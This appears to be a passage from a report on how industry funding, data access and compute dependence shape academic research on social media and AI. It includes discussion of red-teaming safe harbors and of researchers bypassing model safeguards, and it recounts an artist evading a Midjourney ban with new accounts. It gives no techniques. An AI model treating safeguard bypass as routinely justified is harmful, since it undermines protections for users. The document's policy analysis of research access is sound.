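*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, released in January 2026 by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three co-authors, compared researchers' disclosures with public records. It covered 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

They looked for disclosable ties, meaning funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that authors should declare it under a journal's rules. By their reading, the period is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. They counted ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, which all own social media platforms. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.

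| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers in which a reader could find a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie among the authors | 49% |
| Papers with a disclosable tie, among the 227 that declared no competing interests | 42% |
| Authors with a disclosable tie | 21% |
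| Academic editors with a disclosable tie (80 people) | 34% |
| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie (82 people) | 30% |

The gap between 20% and 49% is the main result. Prior collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding. Few authors had worked for the companies. Disclosure did not clearly improve over the years.

Journal editors with ties to industry handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers disclosed the editor's tie. In 11% of the papers they handled, these editors were judging work by their own recent co-authors. The researchers found no editor without industry ties who did this.

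They also estimated that only one in five papers had no author, editor or reviewer with industry ties. This figure is less certain than the 49%, because most journals keep reviewers' names secret. The researchers assumed that a paper had two anonymous reviewers, each as likely to have a tie as the named reviewers. At a rate of 30%, there is about an even chance that at least one of the two has a tie. But the 82 named reviewers had agreed to be identified and may not resemble the rest.

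Only 21% of authors had a tie, but 49% of papers did, partly because a paper counted as tied if even one author was. The ties were concentrated among prominent people. For each author, the researchers added up the years of funding from or collaboration with each company. The average was 1.27 and the highest was 33, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with three or more of the papers were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The study cannot show whether the prominence or the ties came first.

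The study sorted the papers into five groups by the literature they cited. Industry ties were more common than average in research on misinformation sharing and less common in research on the platforms themselves. The other three groups, on mental health, social networks and political behavior, were close to the average. Papers on misinformation sharing each received about half as many citations as papers on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two groups had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers drew more public attention overall. The study cannot distinguish companies choosing researchers whose topics already suit them from researchers changing topics to suit a funder.

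### How much the numbers mean

The researchers did not test whether tied authors reached conclusions that the companies liked, so their findings do not show that ties biased the research. They also defined ties broadly. An author who wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier can count as tied even if the new paper is about X. Many academics would not consider that a competing interest, although it may count as one under the journals' rules.

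But public records miss a lot of funding. The researchers checked the editors' CVs and found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in public data. They could see stock, consulting and unrestricted gifts only if someone had published them. The true share of tied papers, by the same definition, is therefore probably higher than 49%, though much of the missing money may have gone to people they had already counted.

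Outsiders can't easily check the classifications because the researchers withheld the data and code, which would identify individuals. The researchers declared their own ties, including one member's role as senior personnel on a past Meta grant that did not pay him, and two members' affiliation with a center that has received Microsoft funding and computing credits.

Most failures to disclose ties are probably not deliberate. In a 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues blamed the field's habits and a lack of awareness of how industry can affect research. They found several papers whose authors named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests, which suggests these authors were not trying to hide the money.

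The study covers social media, and the rates in AI research could be higher or lower. Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both fields, but AI conferences typically have different disclosure rules from *Nature*. Many more AI papers also have company employees as authors, which makes the tie obvious.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student at New York University (NYU), and Damon McCoy studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser tool that sent the researchers information about the ads each volunteer saw and how advertisers had targeted that person. Two weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop using the tool and take down their earlier results, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented them. In its letter, the company threatened "additional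 enforcement action", BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported.

On August 3, 2021, Facebook closed the researchers' accounts. Mike Clark, a Facebook product director, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021) that the project had collected data by unauthorized means, that the company had spent months trying to offer the researchers a privacy-protecting way to get what they wanted, and that it had acted in line with its privacy program under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order.

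Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, corrected the last point within the week. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on August 5 that the order had not required the shutdown, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Levine added that efforts to shield targeted advertising from scrutiny conflicted with the agency's mission.

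The researchers suspected another motive. Facebook cut off Edelson and McCoy hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook shuts down NYU academics’ research on ads, citing ‘data scraping’* (2021). The timing is suspicious, but Facebook had been threatening to act for almost ten months, so the dispute did not begin with that study.

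The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, noticed that Facebook did not block the browser tool but closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use the company's public research tools. If Facebook was worried about the data that the browser tool collected, this did not solve the problem. Closing an account may be easier than blocking software on volunteers' computers, but the closures cut the researchers off from data that Facebook had approved for research.

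Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Facebook sued the Ad Observatory, but Facebook's announcement and the researchers' lawyers describe a legal threat followed by a loss of access. A company can close an account quickly and without having to defend its reasons to a judge, as it would in a lawsuit. X did sue a research group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, after it reported a rise in hate speech on the platform, but the center is a campaigning nonprofit and not part of a university. X also told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

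Cases like these can make other people more careful. Rebekah Tromble directed an institute at George Washington University that funded research on platforms. She thought the law should protect responsible scraping (the automated collection of data from web pages) and publicly supported projects that did it. But the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Platforms vs. PhDs* reports her saying that her institute could not pay for such tools at the time, because its obligations to the university and its funders meant that it had "to proceed with caution". Nobody would have known that any research had gone unfunded for this reason if she had not told a reporter.

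### Joan Donovan and Harvard

In the NYU case, a company acted against researchers directly. Joan Donovan, a prominent scholar of disinformation, accused her own university, Harvard, of acting on a donor's behalf. She directed the Technology and Social Change Research Project at Harvard's Kennedy School. The project began in 2019 and closed in August 2023, according to Quartz.

In late 2021, Donovan's team began work on a large set of leaked internal Facebook documents. That December, Harvard received $500 million from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Donovan alleges that the school then restricted her speech and dismantled her team. "The mood changed overnight," she wrote in her complaint, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Harvard accused of pushing out scholar to please Facebook founder*. She also alleges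 that Meta pressured the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Elmendorf had advised Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, when she was a student, and that he attended her wedding in 2022, four days before he moved to close Donovan's project.

Harvard gave a different explanation, which Entrepreneur printed. The Kennedy School requires a faculty member to lead every research project, and Donovan was a staff member. The professor who originally led the project had left, and the school had failed to find another with the time and interest to lead it. The school then gave the project more than a year to wind down. Harvard said Donovan "was not fired" and that most of her team had stayed at the school in new roles.

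Donovan was working at Boston University by the time she filed her complaint. She sent it to the Massachusetts attorney general and the US Department of Education, according to GBH News (2023). Bajak (2023) reported in *Whistleblower allegation* that it asked for investigations into "inappropriate influence". Harvard denied her accusations.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A school can have a genuine rule about faculty leadership and still enforce it more eagerly against a project that embarrasses a donor. The Kennedy School's treatment of other projects that lost their faculty leader, and what the dean wrote to colleagues and to Meta, would help show whether that happened here. A friendship with an executive and a large gift are evidence of an opportunity for pressure, but not that anyone applied it.

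By Harvard's own account, Donovan's position was weak. She ran a well-known project, but it could continue only as long as a professor agreed to lead it. With tenure, she would at least have kept a job in which she could continue her work. Donovan told GBH News that she had been "duped, in many ways" into thinking that being at Harvard would protect her.

### Independence by permission

Some of the best-known academics in the field have worked with Meta under written protections. In 2020 Meta let a group of them study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Joshua Tucker of NYU, who co-led the group, called this "crucial to our independence" in an interview with the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020).

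The academics had better terms than many sponsored researchers get. According to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023), where one of them teaches, they chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the writing. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also describes them as fully independent.

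The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and interviewed 41 people. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think that others should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained where the company kept control:

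- The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.
- Meta would not let them invent new changes to the platform and test whether these reduced polarization.
- One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have supplied network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.
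- Meta recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and its researchers expected those papers to find the smallest effects. They were also the quickest to analyze, so there was an innocent reason for the order.

As a result, the first four papers, published in July 2023, mostly reported that changing people's feeds had little effect on their politics. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The academics had refused to meet Meta's public relations staff and had stopped the company from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

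The academics seem to have remained candid. They argued with the company and won several of the arguments. The company mainly influenced what they could study and the order in which they published.

### Sixty-three temporary changes

A more serious problem emerged later with one of the four papers, by Guess and colleagues, which compared Facebook's normal, algorithmically ranked feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed, so the algorithm appeared to protect people from misinformation.

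During those three months, however, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of election fraud, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was unusually strict for part of the time.

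By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of 41% less. If the changes applied only from election day, the figure would be about 32%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and false claims probably surged after the election. But they suggest that the original effect would be smaller and would not disappear.

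In their original paper, Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues thought this caveat did not go far enough, since the system had changed while the experiment was running. In a later exchange, *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifications makes findings hard to replicate.

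Meta had an obvious reason to worry about misinformation that November, so it need not have made the changes to influence the study. The academics' contract left them free to interpret the experiment, but it did not stop the company from altering the experiment's conditions. The project has since published more papers, including *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, which found no detectable effect from removing political ads for six weeks before the election.

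### Why nobody knows the rate

All three cases involve Meta, which now also builds frontier AI models. But the disputes were about social media, and OpenAI or Anthropic might not behave the same way.

Collecting more cases would not show how often critics are silenced, because the well-known cases are not a representative sample. A case becomes public when somebody complains, has lawyers or a reporter to help, and works on something the press finds interesting. If a threat works completely, the case never becomes public. Ten public cases could be all there were, or they could come from a thousand attempts, and we also don't know how many academics criticized a company and provoked no reaction. Some complaints may also be mistaken, so the public count could be too high as well as too low.

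Surveys provide limited evidence. In one from 2022, 4% of American faculty said their institution had disciplined them, or threatened to, over their research, talks or nonacademic publications. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), who cite this figure in *Science under Threat?*, explain that self-censorship is hard to study because papers take years to appear, journals rather than researchers may be avoiding a topic, and the pressure rarely changes suddenly enough for a before-and-after comparison.

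Rohner and colleagues found an exception in American economics. In early 2025 the press reported that federal agencies were screening research for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". Economists post working papers long before journals publish them, so the researchers could see the response quickly. The share of papers using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more among economists at universities that depend heavily on federal research money than among those at universities that depend on it less. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned these subjects, so the decline was not just a change in wording.

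The decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding. This suggests that economists were careful even when a paper had no grant at stake, perhaps for the sake of their university or their next grant application. The evidence is not conclusive, because when Rohner and colleagues classified economists only by their own university, ignoring their co-authors' universities, the effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

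The pressure in that study came from a government, and a company has less power over most academics. But the method could work for AI. If a company abruptly withdrew credits or accounts from a critic, someone could check whether other researchers who relied on that company became less likely to publish critical work than researchers who didn't rely on it. AI researchers post papers early, so any effect should show up within months.

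For now the evidence on AI researchers is mostly anecdotal. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, nine of them academics, about the idea that AI could improve itself in a runaway process. A doctoral student said anyone who raised this at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another participant said academics felt they would "lose funding or something" if they talked about it, but that person worked at a frontier company, where staff discussed the subject freely.

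These remarks suggest a pressure that has little to do with company money. The student feared the scorn of other academics, who were skeptical of dramatic claims about AI. The interviews cannot establish how common this fear was, because only 25 of the 182 people invited volunteered, and views have probably shifted since summer 2025. Still, companies are not to blame for everything academics leave unsaid. Rohner and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that other researchers are often behind scientific censorship.

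### Who speaks openly

Many academics criticize the companies in public. The most prominent is probably Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning and, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, the most cited living computer scientist. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", as recorded in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. In an open letter on October 8, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Later that month he and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international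 AI regulator*.

Bengio may speak out because he risks little by doing so. Nobody is likely to damage his career, and his nonprofit, LawZero, does not depend on the companies he criticizes. Fortune (2025) reported that LawZero started in 2025 with $30 million from philanthropic donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bengio writes that Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million.

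But Bengio's own account complicates this. He was already eminent when, he says, he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says the release of ChatGPT ended it. His seniority was much the same before and after, so it can't be what changed his mind. LawZero's money came later, and may have come partly because he had spoken out. He also has an interest in the October letter, since LawZero needs researchers and he is asking for them.

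Junior researchers sometimes speak out too. Edelson was a doctoral student when she kept studying Facebook after it threatened her with legal action. Donovan, who did not have a faculty post at Harvard, published her full complaint once she had another job. Both suffered more for it than Bengio has, which suggests that job security affects what happens to critics more than whether they speak out. Others in their position may have kept quiet because of the likely consequences, and they would not appear in any list of critics.

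Having their own funding clearly helps universities with some kinds of independence. The academics in the Meta election project could refuse Meta's money because their universities had enough to pay for research assistants and even a public relations firm. Michael Wagner told Hendrix that researchers in many other countries could not have done the same.

Seniority is a less reliable guide to independence. In social media research, the researchers with the most papers in leading journals were the most likely to have industry ties. A famous professor may be safe from retaliation but still have years of collaboration with a company, friends on its staff and students who want to work there. Someone looking for an independent opinion on a platform might do better with a less well-known researcher who has never worked with its owner.

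How AI companies treat critics among their own employees is a separate matter from whether academics can criticize them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI companies, colleagues who were still there publicly endorsed his view, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Google responded to criticism much more harshly when it dismissed Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Professors work for universities, so the question in their case is whether the university will support a critic when a company objects.

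## Does relying on companies' computers and models limit what academics can test?

AI researchers often depend on companies for computers and for the models they study. This limits some tests more than others. A university laboratory can put thousands of questions to a leading chatbot for a few hundred dollars. But it can't look inside the chatbot's model without the company's permission, and it may not be able to repeat the test next year.

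### The compute gap

In late 2024, Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* put companies' compute at more than 1,000 times that of universities. Princeton had announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), then the leading chips for AI, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Harvard had bought 384, which made it one of the best-equipped universities in the world. Academics who had any GPUs typically had between one and eight.

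The gap has probably widened since. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, examined more than 50 leading American research institutions and found that university computing was growing by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national facilities and 78% in industry. At those rates, after five years universities would have 2.3 times as much compute as they started with, national facilities 6 times and industry nearly 18 times. Shu and colleagues blame outdated system designs and fragmented management as well as a lack of money, so universities could narrow the gap a little by sharing idle machines. According to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), the number of researchers who need advanced computing and the price of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

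Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that teams made up only of academics had a shrinking presence in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. More academics were building on models that companies had released. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that influential models would get less outside scrutiny as a result. The academics' retreat coincided with the compute gap, but that doesn't prove the gap caused it, since companies were also hiring many of the people who might have done this research.

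### Are people scarcer than computers?

The best evidence that compute matters less than people think comes from *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked about their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, and 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics and company researchers also reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding projects, although the company researchers may have had faster GPUs.

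But CSET ran the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The respondents worked on everything from robotics to computer vision, and many had no reason to use a very large model. Researchers also tend to plan projects around the compute they have. The survey found that 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years, but some of them may never have considered training a large model. Ahmed and his co-authors interviewed researchers who had abandoned lines of work because they couldn't compete with industry, which suggests that some academics did feel the shortage.

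Even in 2022, academics were more likely than company researchers to tell CSET that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. CSET also found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough. Respondents expected compute to matter less to AI progress in the following decade than in the previous one, but industry has kept adding it rapidly, which suggests that companies disagreed.

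The survey's main finding may well still hold for researchers who test models without training them. Adan and colleagues describe a Barcelona study that used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to run such a study themselves. Hardware was not the obstacle, since the analysis ran on a single consumer-grade GPU. A new survey of people who evaluate frontier models would settle the question better than one of AI researchers in general.

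### What different kinds of criticism cost

Training a frontier model is out of reach for any university. Google used almost $200 million worth of computing to develop its Gemini Ultra model in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. But few critics need to train a frontier model, and running a finished one is much cheaper.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a chatbot gives unsafe medical advice. It writes 2,000 questions and asks each one five times, because the answers vary. Each of the 10,000 exchanges uses about 1,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1,500 output tokens. The laboratory could pay to use a company's closed model, or rent a machine and run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The prices below are assumed round numbers, within the range that customers paid in late 2025.

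| | Closed model, through a paid interface | Open-weight model, on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens | $24 an hour for eight GPUs |
| Amount used | 10 million input tokens, 15 million output tokens | 10 hours |
| Cost | $425 | $240 |

If the rented machine produces 2,000 tokens a second, the test takes just over two hours, which leaves eight for setup and mistakes. The largest open-weight models may need two or more such machines, but the compute would still cost less than the human labor. If doctors checked 1,000 of the answers at 20 an hour, for $150 an hour, they would cost $7,500.

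Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can cost much more because an agent may reread its record of the work at every step. If the laboratory ran 200 tasks five times each, and each run used 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, testing the closed model would cost $11,250 at the same prices, though discounts for repeated text could reduce that considerably. A laboratory could afford this once, but perhaps not for every new model from every company.

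Examining a model's internals means recording the calculations inside it as it answers, or altering them to see what changes. On an open-weight model, a simple study of this kind might cost little more than the questionnaire. Outsiders can't do this on a closed model unless the company makes a special arrangement. Some questions also require changing how a model is trained. Marketplace (2025) reported that the nonprofit EleutherAI built its own models from scratch to study how to keep a model from giving users instructions for biological weapons. A shortage of compute is a serious obstacle to experiments like this. Retraining an open-weight model 50 times, with 100 hours on the rented machine each time, would cost $120,000.

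### How a company can stop a study

Relying on companies' free credits can make a study difficult even if no company objects to its findings, because the credits run out. AfroBench and IrokoBench, two benchmarks for African languages, used credits from two providers and five providers respectively. According to Adan and colleagues, each set of credits had a time limit and required a separate application. None of the five benchmarking projects they examined documented any compute beyond the current project, although new models come out every few months.

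Terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, but a safety researcher may need to do so to find out whether the safeguards work. The researcher's request for dangerous instructions may look the same as a criminal's, so an automated system may suspend both accounts.

A company can also close the account of someone whose results embarrass it. Around the start of 2024 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its product could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened new accounts and published the results with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Southen could get back in because anyone with a credit card could sign up, but a researcher who depended on a special agreement would have found the ban harder to get around.

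Finally, a company can withdraw a model before anyone repeats a study that used it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had used. After researchers protested, the company offered them continued access through a special program. Old models cost money to run and most customers prefer new ones, and nobody was trying to suppress research in this case. But when a critic claims that a model was unsafe, other people need to be able to check, and they can't if the company has withdrawn the model.

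Meredith Whittaker's essay *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) treats such problems as part of academics' broader dependence on technology companies. She argued that AI's advances in the 2010s came largely from data and computing power that a few companies already controlled, so academics who wanted to do leading research had to work on the companies' terms. In her view, this gives researchers a reason to avoid conflict with the companies even if no company ever censors anyone. She also warned that a publicly funded "research cloud" could make the dependence worse, because the government would probably rent it from the same companies.

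Her account of the incentives is convincing, but as with the social media disputes, nobody knows how often researchers keep quiet because of them. The incentive to keep quiet should be weaker for cheap tests, because a researcher who can run a whole study for $425 on an ordinary account has much less to lose than one whose next three years of work depend on donated computing.

### The safe harbor proposal

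In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The promise would cover people who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. Because a company can't easily tell researchers from criminals, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another trusted body could vouch for researchers, and that suspended researchers should have a fair way to appeal. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

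The legal promise has a precedent in computer security, where many companies agree not to sue people who report vulnerabilities responsibly, and it has been easier for AI companies to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer legal protection for security research that follows their rules, and both have paid outsiders to look for ways around their models' safeguards. But protection for security research may not cover a study of racial bias or bad medical advice. Paid programs can also restrict publication. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a way to defeat the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, but participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their findings. Companies have good reason to keep a working method for getting weapons advice secret, but an agreement like this replaces an academic's risk of losing an account with a limit on what they can publish.

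Companies also give credits to outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues considered such programs an inadequate substitute for protection, because the company still chooses who takes part. A safe harbor would protect researchers the company would not have chosen, but it would not cover their compute costs, keep old models running or let anyone see inside a closed model.

### Who designs the test, and who controls the machines?

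Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority (control over what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers) from infrastructure authority (control over the compute, data, funding and model access the test needs). They also ask on what terms evaluators get access, whether that access is adequate for the test, and how independent the evaluators are as a result.

They applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. The results for the eight projects in which African evaluators ran or contributed to tests are as follows.

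| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International multilingual testing | Outside | Outside | None |
| Kenya's AI Safety Institute, testing of agents | Partly African | Outside | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | African | Outside | Partial |
| Lelapa AI | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti | African | African | High |

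Projects with design authority but no infrastructure authority were never more than partly independent. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, this finding is less impressive than it sounds because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The sample is also tiny, and it rests on public documents that may leave out what participants did. Some of the coding is debatable too. Their rule treats credits from a provider as partial control, but they classed Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which all used such credits, as having none. The pattern would hold either way, since Lelapa, which they classed as having partial control, was also only partly independent.

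The cases still show that control over research need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to study how much recorded speech a speech recognition system needs. The study took about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $60 at the rental price in the example above. Sunbird could choose its questions, run the tests and publish without asking a technology company. The cost was low partly because speech recognition is much cheaper to study than a frontier chatbot.

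Wealth doesn't guarantee control over testing either. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes from ten members of an international network. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Neither Canada nor Kenya has a documented role in running the models in any of them, though Canada may have preferred to specialize in other work. In the exercise on agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili, but the leading institutes had built the scoring system.

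Suppose a professor's laboratory at an American university has $10,000 in free credits from the developer of the chatbot in the medical example. The professor chooses the questions, decides what counts as unsafe and can publish the results, so she has full design authority. The credits would pay for 23 runs of the questionnaire, which is plenty, but not for one run of the agent test, and the developer decides whether to renew them. She can't see the model's internals or keep a copy to test again after the company replaces it. In this framework her independence would be partial, about the same as Masakhane's when its researchers built Uhura with OpenAI's credits.

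She could make her test more independent by paying the $425 herself or from a foundation grant. Adan and colleagues count grant money as under the evaluator's control because the foundation can't take it back at will. She would then have no credits to lose, although the developer could still close her account. To reach high independence, she would have to test an open-weight model on a machine the developer doesn't control. That would mean not testing the closed model that patients use, unless the company or the law guaranteed her access to it.

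### Public and university computers

The main American attempt to give academics their own resources is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in 2024 and says it had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026. Critics of AI companies can apply, and Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) lists testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" among the possible uses.

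Public funding for academic AI computing is modest. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the new operations center of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The award does not cover buying infrastructure, according to Grantexec's listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs. Earlier proposals for the NAIRR came to $2.25 billion, according to Gelles and colleagues.

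Much of the rest comes from the companies, as Whittaker feared. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft. Donors can also steer research by specifying what a gift is for. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. At the prices assumed above, $1 million would buy about 2,350 runs of the medical questionnaire or 88 runs of the agent test. Anthropic gave ten researchers access to Claude for work on climate change, which is unlikely to reveal much about what is wrong with Claude.

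A public program can still protect researchers better than a direct gift from a company, because if NSF chooses the projects, the company would find it harder to drop one critic without causing a public dispute. But the government has its own preferences. NSF presents the NAIRR's next phase as a way to advance the White House's AI Action Plan, and the freeze on Harvard's grants in 2025 showed that federal support can stop suddenly. A laboratory that uses both public and donated computing is safer than one that relies entirely on either.

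Some California universities are building or sharing their own systems. The University of California, San Diego, runs open-weight models on its own machines, according to Campus Technology's *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San Diego* (2026). CENIC AIR, a statewide network, had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses by March 2026. *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026) explains that colleges own the hardware while a central team handles operations, security and support. Sharing matters because only 14 of the state's more than 400 colleges and universities are research-intensive institutions that might be able to afford to run such a system alone.

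California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar, according to The Santa Barbara Independent's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). An adviser to the community colleges admitted that their own systems were "not quite necessarily as intuitive" as commercial ones. The universities are still buying from OpenAI.

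These plans are mostly about teaching, privacy and saving money. They would help critics only if researchers could get enough time on the machines, and a busy chatbot for students might take up some of that time. A university also can't run ChatGPT or Claude in its own data center, however many GPUs it buys, because the companies don't release those models' parameters.

### What open-weight models can and can't replace

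Open-weight models solve several of these problems. A laboratory that has downloaded one can keep it indefinitely, rerun an old test on exactly the same model, send a copy to a skeptical colleague, and examine and alter the model's internals. The developer cannot cut off the laboratory's access because of an unwelcome result.

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. This delay hardly matters for many questions. A slightly older model is often enough to study why chatbots flatter their users, or whether a test for dangerous knowledge can be fooled. But if a danger appears only in the most capable models, those months may matter most, because millions of people could be using a closed model before outsiders can study anything comparable.

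Closed products also differ from open-weight models in training as well as ability, and their developers add hidden instructions, filters and sometimes a memory of past conversations. Finding a fault in an open-weight model therefore does not show that ChatGPT shares it, as OpenAI could fairly point out.

A company that publishes one model's parameters may not publish the next model's. Many developers also release parameters without the training data, so a researcher may find a bias but be unable to trace its source. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases its data as well as its models. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a University of Washington professor who works with it, told Marketplace that this kind of research should be possible at more than a few nonprofits and universities. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, wants research that doesn't need help from powerful technology companies,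 but her organization relies partly on donated cloud services.

A laboratory can use an open-weight model to develop a test, look for the cause of a fault and let others check the work, all at its own pace. It can then spend a few hundred dollars to see whether closed models have the same fault. If a company later closes the laboratory's account or retires a closed model, the laboratory will still have its test, its records and the open-weight model, on which anyone can reproduce most of the study.

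## How do tuition, budget cuts and campus AI contracts affect what universities say?

Universities' money problems give them reasons both to promote AI and to play it down, but there is little evidence that they have done either for the money. Their contracts for AI products do not seem to have silenced professors, many of whom have attacked the contracts in public. The contracts may influence administrators more, since they chose the products and now have to defend them.

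### Less money from states and from Washington

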